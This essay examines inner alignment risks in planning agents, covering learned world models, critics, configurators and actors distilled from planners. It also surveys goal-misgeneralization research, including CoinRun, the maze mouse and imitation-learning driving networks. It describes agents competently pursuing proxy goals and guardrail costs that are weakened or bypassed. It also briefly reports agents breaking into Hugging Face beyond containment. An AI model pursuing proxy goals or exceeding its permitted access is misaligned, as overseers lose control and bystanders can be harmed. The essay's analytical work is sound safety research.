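# Inner Alignment Risks in the Learned Actors and World Models of Planning Agents

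## What parts make up a planning agent, and where could a wrong goal enter?

A planning agent is an AI system that predicts the results of several possible courses of action, scores each prediction with a cost function, and carries out the course with the lowest cost. Engineers have controlled machines this way since the 1960s and call the method model-predictive control. Recent proposals replace the engineers' hand-written prediction equations with a neural network that learns from video and sensor data how the world responds to actions. This could extend the method to systems too complicated to describe with a few equations, such as a household robot or a chemical plant.

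People write the planning agent's cost function, and advocates of the design argue that this makes the agent controllable because anyone can read the function to learn the agent's goal. But training produces nearly all the other parts, including the network that predicts the future and a second network that acts without planning when planning would take too long. Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained part pursues its training objective or some other goal that happened to coincide with that objective during training.

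The most prominent design of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), names the parts and explains how they connect, but leaves several of them unspecified.

### The modules

LeCun's planning agent has six parts. The perception module is an encoder that turns sensor data into a list of numbers, s, representing the state of the world. The world model takes a state and an imagined action and predicts the next state, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]). It works on these abstract representations and leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun calls it the most complex piece of the architecture.

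The cost module reads a state and outputs a single number, the "energy", which measures how bad that state is for the agent. It has two halves:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Designers write the intrinsic cost (IC), and training never changes it. For a robot, it might include terms for overloaded joints, a low battery or dangerous heat, and LeCun would also include social drives, such as a cost for the pain of nearby humans. The trainable cost (TC), or critic, is a learned network that predicts future intrinsic cost. Training retrieves a past state from the agent's own records, along with the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and that later cost. With a good critic, the agent can predict whether a task will go well without running the world model to the end of it.

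The intrinsic cost and the critic are each a weighted sum of smaller terms. The intrinsic cost is IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s), and the critic has the same form with weights v. The critic learns from states and costs stored in the short-term memory.

LeCun's actor module has two components. One is an optimizer that searches over sequences of actions. The other, which he calls the policy module, is a learned network that maps a state to an action without searching. For clarity, we call the optimizer the planner and use "actor" only for the learned network.

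The last part is the configurator, which sets up all the other modules for the task at hand. It sets subgoals and the weights u and v, which determine how much each part of the cost counts at a given moment. LeCun calls it "the most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals.

### One decision with planning

LeCun calls planning "Mode-2", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", or deliberate thought. Suppose a warehouse robot stands three metres from a shelf, with a person in the way. Its designers have written two costs: the distance left to the shelf, in whole metres, and 50 for any state in which the robot touches a person. Both weights are 1, and the critic outputs zero for now.

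The encoder first turns the camera image into a state, s[0]. The planner then puts forward a sequence of actions, say three steps straight ahead. The world model predicts the state after the first step, takes that prediction as the starting point for the second step, and so on to the end of the sequence. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

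The straight route has predicted distances of 2, 1 and 0 and a predicted contact with the person at the second step, for a total of 53.

The planner then searches for actions with a lower total. Because every module is differentiable, it can calculate how a slight change in each action would affect the total, and adjust the actions to lower it. If the actions are discrete, it can use tree search or a similar method instead. Its search budget is the number of candidates it can evaluate before it has to act. In the warehouse, it finds a detour of one step sideways and then two forward, with predicted distances of 3, 2 and 1 and no contact. The total is 6, which is lower than before, so the planner chooses the detour.

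The robot takes only the first step or first few steps of the detour. Then the camera takes a new image and the procedure starts over, which gives the agent a chance to correct a bad forecast before acting on much of it. The agent stores the states and their costs in memory for the critic to learn from. The critic matters even in this small case, because the forecast for the detour stops a metre short of the shelf and the critic has to estimate the cost of the rest.

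### One decision without planning

In "Mode-1", the encoder produces s[0], the actor outputs an action a[0] = A(s[0]), and the robot moves. The world model predicts nothing before the action. The cost module computes a cost for the current state, but only to store it in memory, so it doesn't affect the choice of action. If the warehouse robot steps around the person in Mode-1, it does so without adding up predicted costs, because training left the actor with a disposition to step around people.

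The reactive mode is useful because planning takes a lot of computation and ties up the only world model in LeCun's agent, which can serve just one complex task at a time. A reactive decision takes one pass through one network, and several actors can run at once. LeCun proposes that the agent work out a new skill by planning and then train an actor on the results, until the skill "no longer requires careful planning." Such an agent would therefore do more and more of its familiar work without using the cost function to choose its actions.

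### The claim that such an agent is controllable

LeCun's argument depends on when an agent uses its objective. In a purely reactive network, the objective shapes the weights during training, and afterward the weights alone determine how the network responds. A planner still uses its objective after training, evaluating the cost at every decision. Changing the cost therefore changes its behavior immediately, without retraining. In an unfamiliar situation, the planner searches for actions that lower the cost there instead of repeating a habit that no longer fits.

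LeCun (2026) gave the strongest version of the claim that planning agents can be safe by design in *World Models*, a June talk at ETH Zurich. In his design, developers supplement the task objective with guardrail objectives, which penalize any predicted state in which someone gets hurt. He said that developers can make a large language model safe only by fine-tuning it, and that a clever enough user can always undo that conditioning. He called his kind of planner "intrinsically safe" and said nobody can jailbreak it, since it "can do nothing but optimize the guardrail objectives and the task objective." He also told Newsweek in 2025 that such systems are controllable because "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*).

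The 2022 paper adds that the intrinsic cost "must be immutable", closed to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors." If the agent could change its basic drives through learning, the cost its designers specified would be only a starting point.

AMI Labs, which LeCun co-founded around the time he left Meta in late 2025, has $1.03 billion to spend on this approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In September 2026, one of its vice presidents said it was in a "research and building phase", according to a TechCrunch report cited in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). AMI's researchers have published methods for training world models and planning with them in simple tasks. But in *World Models* (2026), the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun disclosed little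 about the company's own agents except that they use a world model to search for actions.

The claim is nearly true by definition for the search procedure, since that procedure minimizes C, but not for the whole agent. In the Zurich talk, LeCun allowed that standing up from a chair "could be just a policy", meaning Mode-1. He criticizes other people's systems for acting without foresight. In his Brown slides, he describes agents built on language models as mapping states to actions with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous." The actor in his own design also maps states to actions. He could answer that it copies actions the planner has already checked, but that difference holds only in situations like the ones the planner checked.

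LeCun does not seem to consider wrong goals a real problem even in today's agents. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

### What it means for a trained part to have the wrong goal

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle was an optimizer, but the cap itself isn't one because it doesn't search for anything.

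A learning algorithm is an optimizer, since it searches for good network weights. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimizer too. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", because it sits one level below the algorithm that produced it. Nobody writes its objective, so training settles on whatever objective happened to produce good scores. LeCun's planner is not a mesa-optimizer, since engineers build its search and supply its cost function. His actor would be one if training gave it its own search procedure.

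Two kinds of misalignment are then possible. Outer alignment is agreement between what the designers want and the explicit objective, which is the cost function they write and the planner minimizes. Suppose the warehouse designers had assigned contact with a person a cost of 2 instead of 50. The straight route would cost 5 and the detour 6, so the robot would walk into the person even though every module worked correctly. This would be an outer alignment failure, and faithful planning would not fix it because the error is in the cost function.

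Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment for mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that run a search of their own, as agreement between the network's internal objective and its training objective. A network that runs no search can also pursue something other than its training objective, so a wider definition is more useful for LeCun's agent. In this wider sense, inner alignment is agreement between what a trained component pursues, by whatever mechanism, and its training objective.

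In their example, a developer trains an agent to navigate mazes, rewarding it with 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards, and the developer can't tell from training scores which goal the agent has learned. The developer then moves the agent to mazes with blue doors and various red objects. The agent may go to the blue door. It may fail to reach anything, which would be an ordinary loss of skill. Or it may consistently navigate with skill to the red objects.

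That last outcome is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in situations unlike those of training. "Reach something red" is a proxy goal, one that matches the objective in training but differs from it elsewhere. The maze is a thought experiment, so it shows that such an outcome is coherent but not how often training produces it.

An observer could infer an objective that explains the agent's behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioral objective. For the red-seeking agent, it is "reach something red", whether the network plans a route to the red object or just turns toward red patches in its field of view. The observer can therefore detect a wrong goal without knowing whether the network contains a mesa-optimizer.

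LeCun's planner has an advantage in this maze over an actor trained only on red-door mazes, which might not head for the blue door. Given a written cost function that measures distance to the nearest door, the planner would head for the blue door as long as its perception and world model still represent it as a door.

### Four ways past the written cost

The warehouse robot can walk into the person even when its designers have correctly set the penalty for contact at 50. In the table, one part changes at a time and the intrinsic cost terms stay as written.

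| What goes wrong | Cost of straight route | Cost of detour | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 + 50 = 53 | 6 | Detour |
| World model fails to predict the contact | 3 | 6 | Walks into the person |
| Configurator sets the weight on contact to 0.05 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 6 | Walks into the person |
| Critic adds 50 to the last state of the detour | 53 | 6 + 50 = 56 | Walks into the person |
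| Actor chooses alone | Not computed | Not computed | Whatever the actor outputs |

The world model might fail to predict the contact because the people in its training data always stepped aside. This error need not involve a goal. The planner minimizes cost as designed, but for a predicted future that will not happen. Perception creates a related weakness, because the intrinsic cost is computed from the learned representation s rather than directly from the world. Designers can freeze the cost function, but if further training changes how s encodes a person, the frozen function may no longer respond to people.

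A wrong goal could enter more directly through the configurator, because its job is to set goals. LeCun recognizes part of this risk and suggests that the configurator should only adjust the weights of the intrinsic cost, because anything more complex could make the agent's basic drives "difficult to control, including cost terms that implement safety guardrails." But his formula sets no minimum for the weights, and a guardrail with a weight near zero is effectively switched off. He also doesn't specify what objective would train the configurator, and without one, nobody can say what it would mean for this module to be inner-aligned.

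The critic's output goes directly into the sum that the planner minimizes. In the table's example, the critic might have learned from weeks when the side aisle was crowded, so the planner avoids the aisle even though it is now empty. LeCun also mentions that the agent could learn parts of the critic by watching expert teachers and inferring what objective they seem to be pursuing. Either way, the planner is minimizing something that no designer wrote. The 2022 paper acknowledges this when it says that the method differs from classical optimal control in that "the world model and the cost function are learned", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent can only do what its written objectives demand.

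The actor can go wrong even if the world model is accurate, the weights are sensible and the critic is well trained, because in Mode-1 the robot moves without using any of them. What the actor does in front of the person depends on what it learned by imitating the planner's past decisions.

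## How is a planner's behavior copied into a reactive actor?

The main reason to build a reactive actor is speed, because planning is slow. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a world model called V-JEPA 2-AC that predicts how the camera image of a tabletop robot arm will change when the gripper moves. A person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the planner searches for the movement whose predicted outcome most resembles it. In each of ten rounds, the planner tries 800 candidate movements, then samples new ones around the best of them. It looks only one step ahead, yet each action takes 16 seconds to compute on one high-end gaming graphics card. The team allowed 18 actions for picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, so the computation alone can last almost five minutes. With Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, a single action took four minutes,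 even though the planner tried only a tenth as many candidates.

LeWorldModel, which LeCun and four co-authors published in 2026, is far smaller, but its planner still runs the world model 45,000 times per search. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, measured about 10.5 seconds of computation per episode on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, and the planner carries out 25 actions after each search before taking a new observation, so it searches only twice. Each search therefore takes roughly five seconds, which is a long time for a robot that has to step around people.

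### The training rule

LeCun's procedure compiles Mode-2 into Mode-1. The agent first plans as usual and stores each state s together with the action ǎ(s) that the planner settled on. Training then adjusts the actor's weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = average over stored states s of D(ǎ(s), A(s))

Here A(s) is the actor's output, and D is a divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two actions match. Researchers call this distillation, or amortization, because the agent runs the search once and reuses the result.

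LeCun leaves the choice of D open, but the choice matters. Suppose the warehouse robot could pass the person on either side at the same cost. A planner that samples its candidates at random will step left (−1) about half the time and right (+1) the other half. If D is the squared difference, the single action with the lowest average loss is 0, which takes the robot straight ahead into the person, even though every example in the training data was safe. An actor that outputs separate probabilities for left and right avoids this particular problem.

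### What signal the actor receives

In LeCun's version, information flows only from the planner to the actor, and each example consists of a state and the action the planner chose there.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, repeatedly copies the results of a tree search into a network. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then runs 800 simulated continuations, using the network's probabilities to decide which moves to explore. Suppose it tries one move 600 times, another 150 times and a third 50 times. Those counts become target probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and training pushes the network's probabilities p toward the targets π by minimizing −Σ π log p. The improved network guides the next search, which usually plays better than the network alone and so supplies better targets.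 The counts carry more information than a single action because they also show how much the search favored the other moves. They still contain no costs, but this isn't a problem for AlphaZero because the goal of chess never changes.

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, have no planner to copy. The actor chooses an action in an imagined state, and the world model predicts the next state and the reward. This repeats for about 15 steps, and a critic estimates the reward after that. The original Dreamer calculates how a slight change in the actor's weights would alter the total reward, then adjusts the weights to increase it. LeCun's planner can use the same kind of gradient to improve a single plan, which it then discards, whereas Dreamer stores the improvement in the actor's weights. The later DreamerV3 instead makes actions more probable when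 the imagined outcome is better than the critic predicted. Both versions train the actor directly on the objective, so a collision with a penalty of 50 has far more influence than an extra metre with a penalty of 1.

*LePlanner* (2026) applies this approach to the kind of world model LeCun favors. It freezes the world model and trains a controller through it to reach a goal state and stay there, without showing the controller any expert actions. The accuracy of the world model's predictions limits how well an actor can learn in imagination, and errors compound as the imagined sequence gets longer.

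### What the copied action leaves out

The warehouse robot could also wait two steps for the person to move on and then step forward. The predicted distances are 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 8. The detour's total is 6, so the planner chooses it, and the stored example pairs this state with a sideways step.

Now the designers decide to keep robots out of the side aisle, so they add a cost of 10 for every predicted state in it. This raises the detour's cost to 36, and the planner switches to waiting at its next decision. The actor still steps sideways, as it learned to do under the old cost, because its weights haven't changed and nothing in the camera image reflects the new rule. Engineers can rerun the planner under the new cost and retrain the actor, but until they finish, the agent will wait when it plans and step sideways when it doesn't.

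The training data doesn't include the totals of 6, 8 and 53, so a detour that won by 2 points and one that won by 47 produce the same example. The distillation loss also measures only how far the actor's action is from the planner's, not how serious the mistake would be. If one stored state in 10,000 has a person in the way, an actor that walks straight ahead there and copies the planner perfectly everywhere else gets an almost perfect training score. Because the examples don't include reasons, an actor could reproduce every example while pursuing a proxy goal.

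One partial remedy is to make the goal an input. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network that takes the current state, the goal state and the number of steps remaining, and outputs the next action. It learns from recorded demonstrations rather than by copying the planner, and treats whatever state the demonstrator reached some steps later as if it had been the goal. The network matched or beat LeWorldModel's planner in seven of eight comparisons and needed 100 to 130 times less computation per decision. When moving a cube with a simulated arm, it succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the planner.

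Some of that advantage probably comes from more frequent observations, since the network gets a new image after every action. The network does worse on tasks that need a long chain of contacts. On Push-T, its success rate fell from 94% when the goal was 5 steps away to 70% at 50 steps, and the planner could beat it given a large enough search budget. But for routine tasks, results like these give engineers little reason to run the planner.

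This network would respond immediately to a new destination but not to the new rule about the side aisle, because its goal input can only describe how the world should look at the end, and the rule concerns the route. Making the goal an input therefore keeps the actor up to date only with changes that the designers anticipated when they chose the inputs.

*LeFlow* (2026) keeps more of the planner. A trained network generates whole candidate paths from the current state to the goal, then the frozen world model simulates each one and scores how close it gets to the goal. Changing the cost function could still affect which path is chosen, but only among those the network generated.

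### Actor divergence

Many agents train the planner's world model, the critic and the actor together while the planner controls the robot. In *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a problem with this arrangement that they call actor divergence. The planner gathers all the data, but the actor would have acted differently, so the data reflect the planner's behavior rather than the actor's.

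The harm comes from errors in the critic, which in these systems estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The critic learns from the actions the planner took, so its estimates are unreliable for actions the planner almost never took. The algorithm then trains the actor to choose actions with a high Q, which may be these rarely taken actions. Overestimates do most of the damage because they train the actor to choose actions that are worse than the critic predicts.

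In the warehouse, the planner never makes the robot run at people, so the critic has no data on what happens when it does. If the critic overrates running at people, training moves the actor toward doing it. The planner still controls the robot, so no collision occurs to correct the error. The engineers might not discover it until they let the actor control the robot.

BOOM, the remedy that Zhan and colleagues propose, trains the actor both to choose actions to which the critic gives a high Q, as before, and to assign higher probability to the planner's stored actions. Some of these stored actions date from early in training and are poor, so BOOM weights each one in proportion to exp(Q). An action with a Q that is 2 points higher counts about seven times as much. The actor in turn gives the planner a starting point for its search, forming a loop much like AlphaZero's.

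For the second part, BOOM uses a divergence that penalizes the actor for giving low probability to actions the planner takes. When Zhan and colleagues fitted a single-peaked actor to a planner with two peaks, the actor's distribution spread across both. They prefer this to the reverse divergence, which settles on one peak and may pick the worse one. Their version also scored higher when they tested both on a simulated running dog. But for a robot choosing between left and right, spreading across both peaks puts the center of the actor's distribution on the person.

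They also prove a bound. If the divergence between planner and actor is at most ε, then their expected returns differ by at most

R_max / (1 − γ) × √(2ε)

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the returns can differ by up to 14 points on a scale that ends at 100. That is a loose guarantee for a fairly close copy. The proof also assumes more than the theorem mentions, namely that planner and actor stay close in the states they visit as well as in the actions they choose. An actor that makes small errors can drift into places the planner never went, and then the assumption fails.

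BOOM, which trains the actor on both imitation of the planner and the critic's values, scored higher than methods that use only one of these, especially on harder tasks. On seven simulated tasks with humanoid and dog bodies, BOOM averaged a return of 878, compared with 836 for BMPC, which uses only imitation, and 746 for TD-MPC2, which uses only the critic's values. On seven harder humanoid tasks, BOOM averaged 821, BMPC 512 and TD-MPC2 339. Zhan and colleagues ran each method three times per task. The planner still chooses the action at test time, so these scores measure the planner and actor together, and an actor working by itself could do much worse.

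### Copying the score along with the plan

Driving is a natural place to drop the planner after training, since a car has to react in a fraction of a second. *WPT* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2025) trains a slow teacher and a fast student. The teacher proposes several paths for the car, a world model predicts how the surrounding traffic will develop, and a learned reward model scores each path. Part of the score measures closeness to what a human driver did, and the rest covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. The teacher takes 312 milliseconds to choose the path with the best score, while the student outputs a single path in 64 milliseconds without a world model.

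The student learns from the teacher in two ways. It imitates the teacher's internal representation of the plan, which is ordinary distillation. It also submits its own path to the reward model during training, and a second loss penalizes any gap between its score and the score of the teacher's best path. Jiang and colleagues added these signals one at a time and compared the planned paths with recorded human driving:

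| What the student learned from | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.88 m | 1.06% |
| Teacher's plan representation | 0.69 m | 0.86% |
| Plan representation and human-likeness score | 0.68 m | 0.25% |
| Plan representation and all scores | 0.66 m | 0.24% |
| (The teacher itself) | 0.61 m | 0.11% |

Copying the plan brought the student's paths much closer to the human's but removed less than a fifth of the collisions. Adding a score removed most of the rest, while the average distance hardly changed. This fits the warehouse example, where an actor can match the planner closely on average and still fail in the few states where failure does the most harm. Oddly, nearly all of the improvement from scoring came from the human-likeness score. The scores for collisions and road boundaries only lowered the collision rate from 0.25% to 0.24%, so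 the student may have learned to drive more like a person rather than to avoid crashes.

The results in the table come from recorded scenes in which other cars can't react. In a driving simulator where they can, the student completed 45% of routes successfully, compared with 34% for the same network trained without a teacher and 55% for the teacher. After training, Jiang and colleagues discard the teacher and the world model, and the student drives without using the reward model. If the designers later changed the reward to keep the car farther from cyclists, the car would drive as before until they trained a new student.

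## Can a copied actor end up pursuing a proxy goal?

The actions that an actor copies from a planner can be consistent with more than one goal. Suppose the warehouse robot carries parcels to a packing table beside an orange pillar at the north end of the hall. "Go to the table", "go to the pillar" and "go to the north end of the hall" then produce the same actions. The distillation loss is equally low for all three rules, so the actor learns whichever is easiest for the network to pick up. That may be the pillar rule, because the pillar looks much the same from every side, while the table looks different with every load of parcels.

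Suppose the planner has completed 1,000 episodes, and in 2 of them someone had moved the table away from the pillar. An actor that heads for the pillar agrees with the planner in 998 episodes, or 99.8%. The agreement is even higher when counted by action. If each episode takes 20 actions and the routes to the table and the pillar share the first 10, the actor differs from the planner in 20 of 20,000 actions, or 0.1%, which engineers would probably attribute to noise.

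Then the company opens a second warehouse, where the table and the pillar are apart in half the episodes. In those episodes, the actor delivers to the wrong place. The planner still delivers every parcel to the table, as long as its perception and world model work in the new building.

The two odd episodes push the actor toward the right rule. But a large network can also memorize them as exceptions and head for the pillar the rest of the time, so even perfect agreement in training wouldn't show that it had learned the right rule. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from human demonstrations, describes a similar problem. If a bowl always stands next to the cup, the robot may locate the cup by looking for the bowl and still grasp the cup every time in training.

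### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The argument shows that a copied actor could learn a proxy goal, but not that real networks do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiments on this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The agents played games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few.

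In the game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was put in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have, so it wasn't wholly indifferent to it. This is still the standard example of goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain the concept.

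A second agent, a mouse in a maze, learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, which made the corner an imperfect guide. The mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. This matters for the packing table because it shows that an agent can keep pursuing a proxy despite some evidence against it.

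In another maze, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The team then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in color but not shape, 89% of the time (n=102, excluding trials where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than color in 108 agents trained to reach colored shapes in mazes, each tested on 276 pairs of objects. It seems hard to predict which feature a network will learn to pursue.

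Brown and Young also found that the agents' choices were fairly consistent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. When they trained an agent on one goal and then another, it still favored features of the first goal. If engineers change the cost function and retrain an actor, it might similarly retain some preferences from the old cost, though nobody has shown this for distillation.

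In the last of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

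### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

The CoinRun agent had an actor and a critic. As in DreamerV3, training made an action more probable when it turned out better than the critic had predicted, so the critic's estimates helped shape the actor. Langosco and colleagues wanted to know whether the two had learned the same wrong goal.

They first measured what the critic valued, using 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated how much each part of the image influenced the estimate, and found that the wall at the end of the level had at least as much influence as the coin. The critic had evidently learned to value reaching the wall, which in training was always next to the coin.

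The second test made the end wall permeable to distinguish "reach the wall" from "keep moving right", which produce identical behavior in ordinary levels because the agent has to stop at the wall. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would stay at the permeable wall or turn back after passing through it. Instead, the actor ran through the wall and kept going right every time it got there (n=114), although in a typical episode the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

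Langosco and colleagues describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy." The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, the critic learned to value the wall, and the actor learned to move right. The critic and the actor each learned something that correlated with their training signal in the levels they had seen. The actor made a further mistake rather than copying the critic's. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

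A planning agent's actor also learns from another component's output, in this case the planner's. The planner is a better teacher than the CoinRun critic because it minimizes a cost that people wrote, but the permeable wall suggests that a better teacher may not be enough. In the first warehouse, the planner's actions are correct in all 1,000 episodes, and the actor can still learn to go to the pillar. An engineer who reads the cost function and confirms that the planner minimizes it still knows little about what the actor will do in the second warehouse.

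The parallel is imperfect because the CoinRun actor learned from actual rewards as well as from the critic's estimates. The test also covers only one game and one training method.

AlphaZero is a closer match in one respect, because its network learns from the results of a search. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports an experiment with AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check the network in every legal position. In many positions, the network picked the winning move but predicted a loss. In a related experiment in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), AlphaZero played considerably worse when its network chose moves without the search. So a search-trained agent's move choices and predictions can be inconsistent, and a network that learns to copy a search can play much worse than the search. But both results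 involve mistakes in trying to win, not the pursuit of a proxy goal.

### Is it a goal or only a habit?

One could object that an actor that always runs to the right has a habit and not a goal, just as water reliably flows downhill without having a goal. On this view, "goal misgeneralization" is a grand name for an ordinary failure to generalize.

Langosco and colleagues answer with a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, which compares two ways of predicting what a system does. The first treats it as a device, with a rule that assigns an output to each input. The second treats it as an agent that is optimizing some function. Given an observed path τ, one calculates how probable the path is under each description, averaged over all the candidate devices d or reward functions R:

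p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average larger than p_device for the paths it takes there.

Suppose the robot has only learned to go left for six metres and then straight ahead. If it starts from a different corner, it will end up somewhere arbitrary, and the device description will predict its behaviour better. But if it reaches the pillar from every corner and finds its way around shelves that weren't there before, then "it goes to the pillar" predicts all those routes. A list of separate habits could predict them too, but the right list is one of a vast number of possible lists, so its prior probability is tiny.

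Langosco and colleagues tried the calculation on a small grid. A path that led competently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For a path that got stuck when the starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. They generated these paths to illustrate each case, so the results show that the definition can separate clear examples. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for anything as complicated as CoinRun, and the claim that the agent there had a goal rests on people watching it play. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition never specifies what counts as low reward.

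Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, don't use the probabilities. They consider a system's behavior consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, they also require, unlike Langosco and colleagues, that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training would get it to do the task well. Otherwise they consider it a failure of capability.

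The main example is an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When that partner was replaced with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it too, moving skilfully around obstacles and collecting repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward. When its view was flipped upside down instead, it got stuck. An agent that is stuck or moving at random scores about 0 or 1, while the one that followed the bad partner scored far below zero. Competently pursuing the wrong thing does more damage than incompetence, which seems a good enough reason to keep the word "goal".

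The objection does have some force against one-line descriptions of a network's goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking networks. The network often went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese, and several of its channels tracked the cheese's location. So it had the information needed to pursue the intended goal, and was probably pursuing a mixture of the corner and the cheese.

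### Actors that learned by imitation

All the agents in those experiments learned from rewards, but an actor in LeCun's design learns from a planner's actions, so the results may not apply to it. Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the real objective. The proxy may depend on simpler features, or it may provide feedback more often, as collecting keys does compared with opening chests. The second reason mostly disappears in distillation, because the planner's actions provide feedback at every step. The first still applies, and it explains the pillar case.

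Nobody appears to have distilled a planner that uses a learned world model into an actor and then checked whether the actor pursues a proxy goal. There also seems to be no published test of goal misgeneralization in Dreamer or TD-MPC2 agents. The closest evidence comes from research on imitation.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on, and on the road it doesn't brake for pedestrians. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better. They reproduced the effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The network that saw this number was better at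 predicting the expert's moves on held-out recordings, and worse at playing.

Another example comes from an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that didn't, but it covered about half the distance (145 compared with 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38). This is worrying for anyone distilling a planner, because the network that scored better on held-out examples drove worse.

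Like the pillar-seeking actor, these networks copied a correlate of the right action. But they then drove or played badly, rather than doing something else well. Causal confusion therefore confirms the first half of the argument, that imitation can settle on the wrong feature, but not that the result is competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

Research on simulated driving comes closer, because the expert is often a hand-written planner. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) studied networks that learn to imitate such an expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network gets camera and laser data along with a target point, a spot in the middle of the lane that marks the route. These points are about 30 metres apart, and the expert's path always runs through them. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, which didn't happen in the training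 data, the networks steered toward the nearest target point. This usually brought the car back to its lane, but when the next point lay around a bend, some networks cut the corner and drove into the opposing lane.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that the problem persisted in a stronger successor. The expert searches a lane map to find its route, and brakes when it forecasts a collision. When the target point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the network that copied this expert became "goal-fixated", steering hard toward the point and ignoring traffic and obstacles. This happened in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility doesn't explain it.

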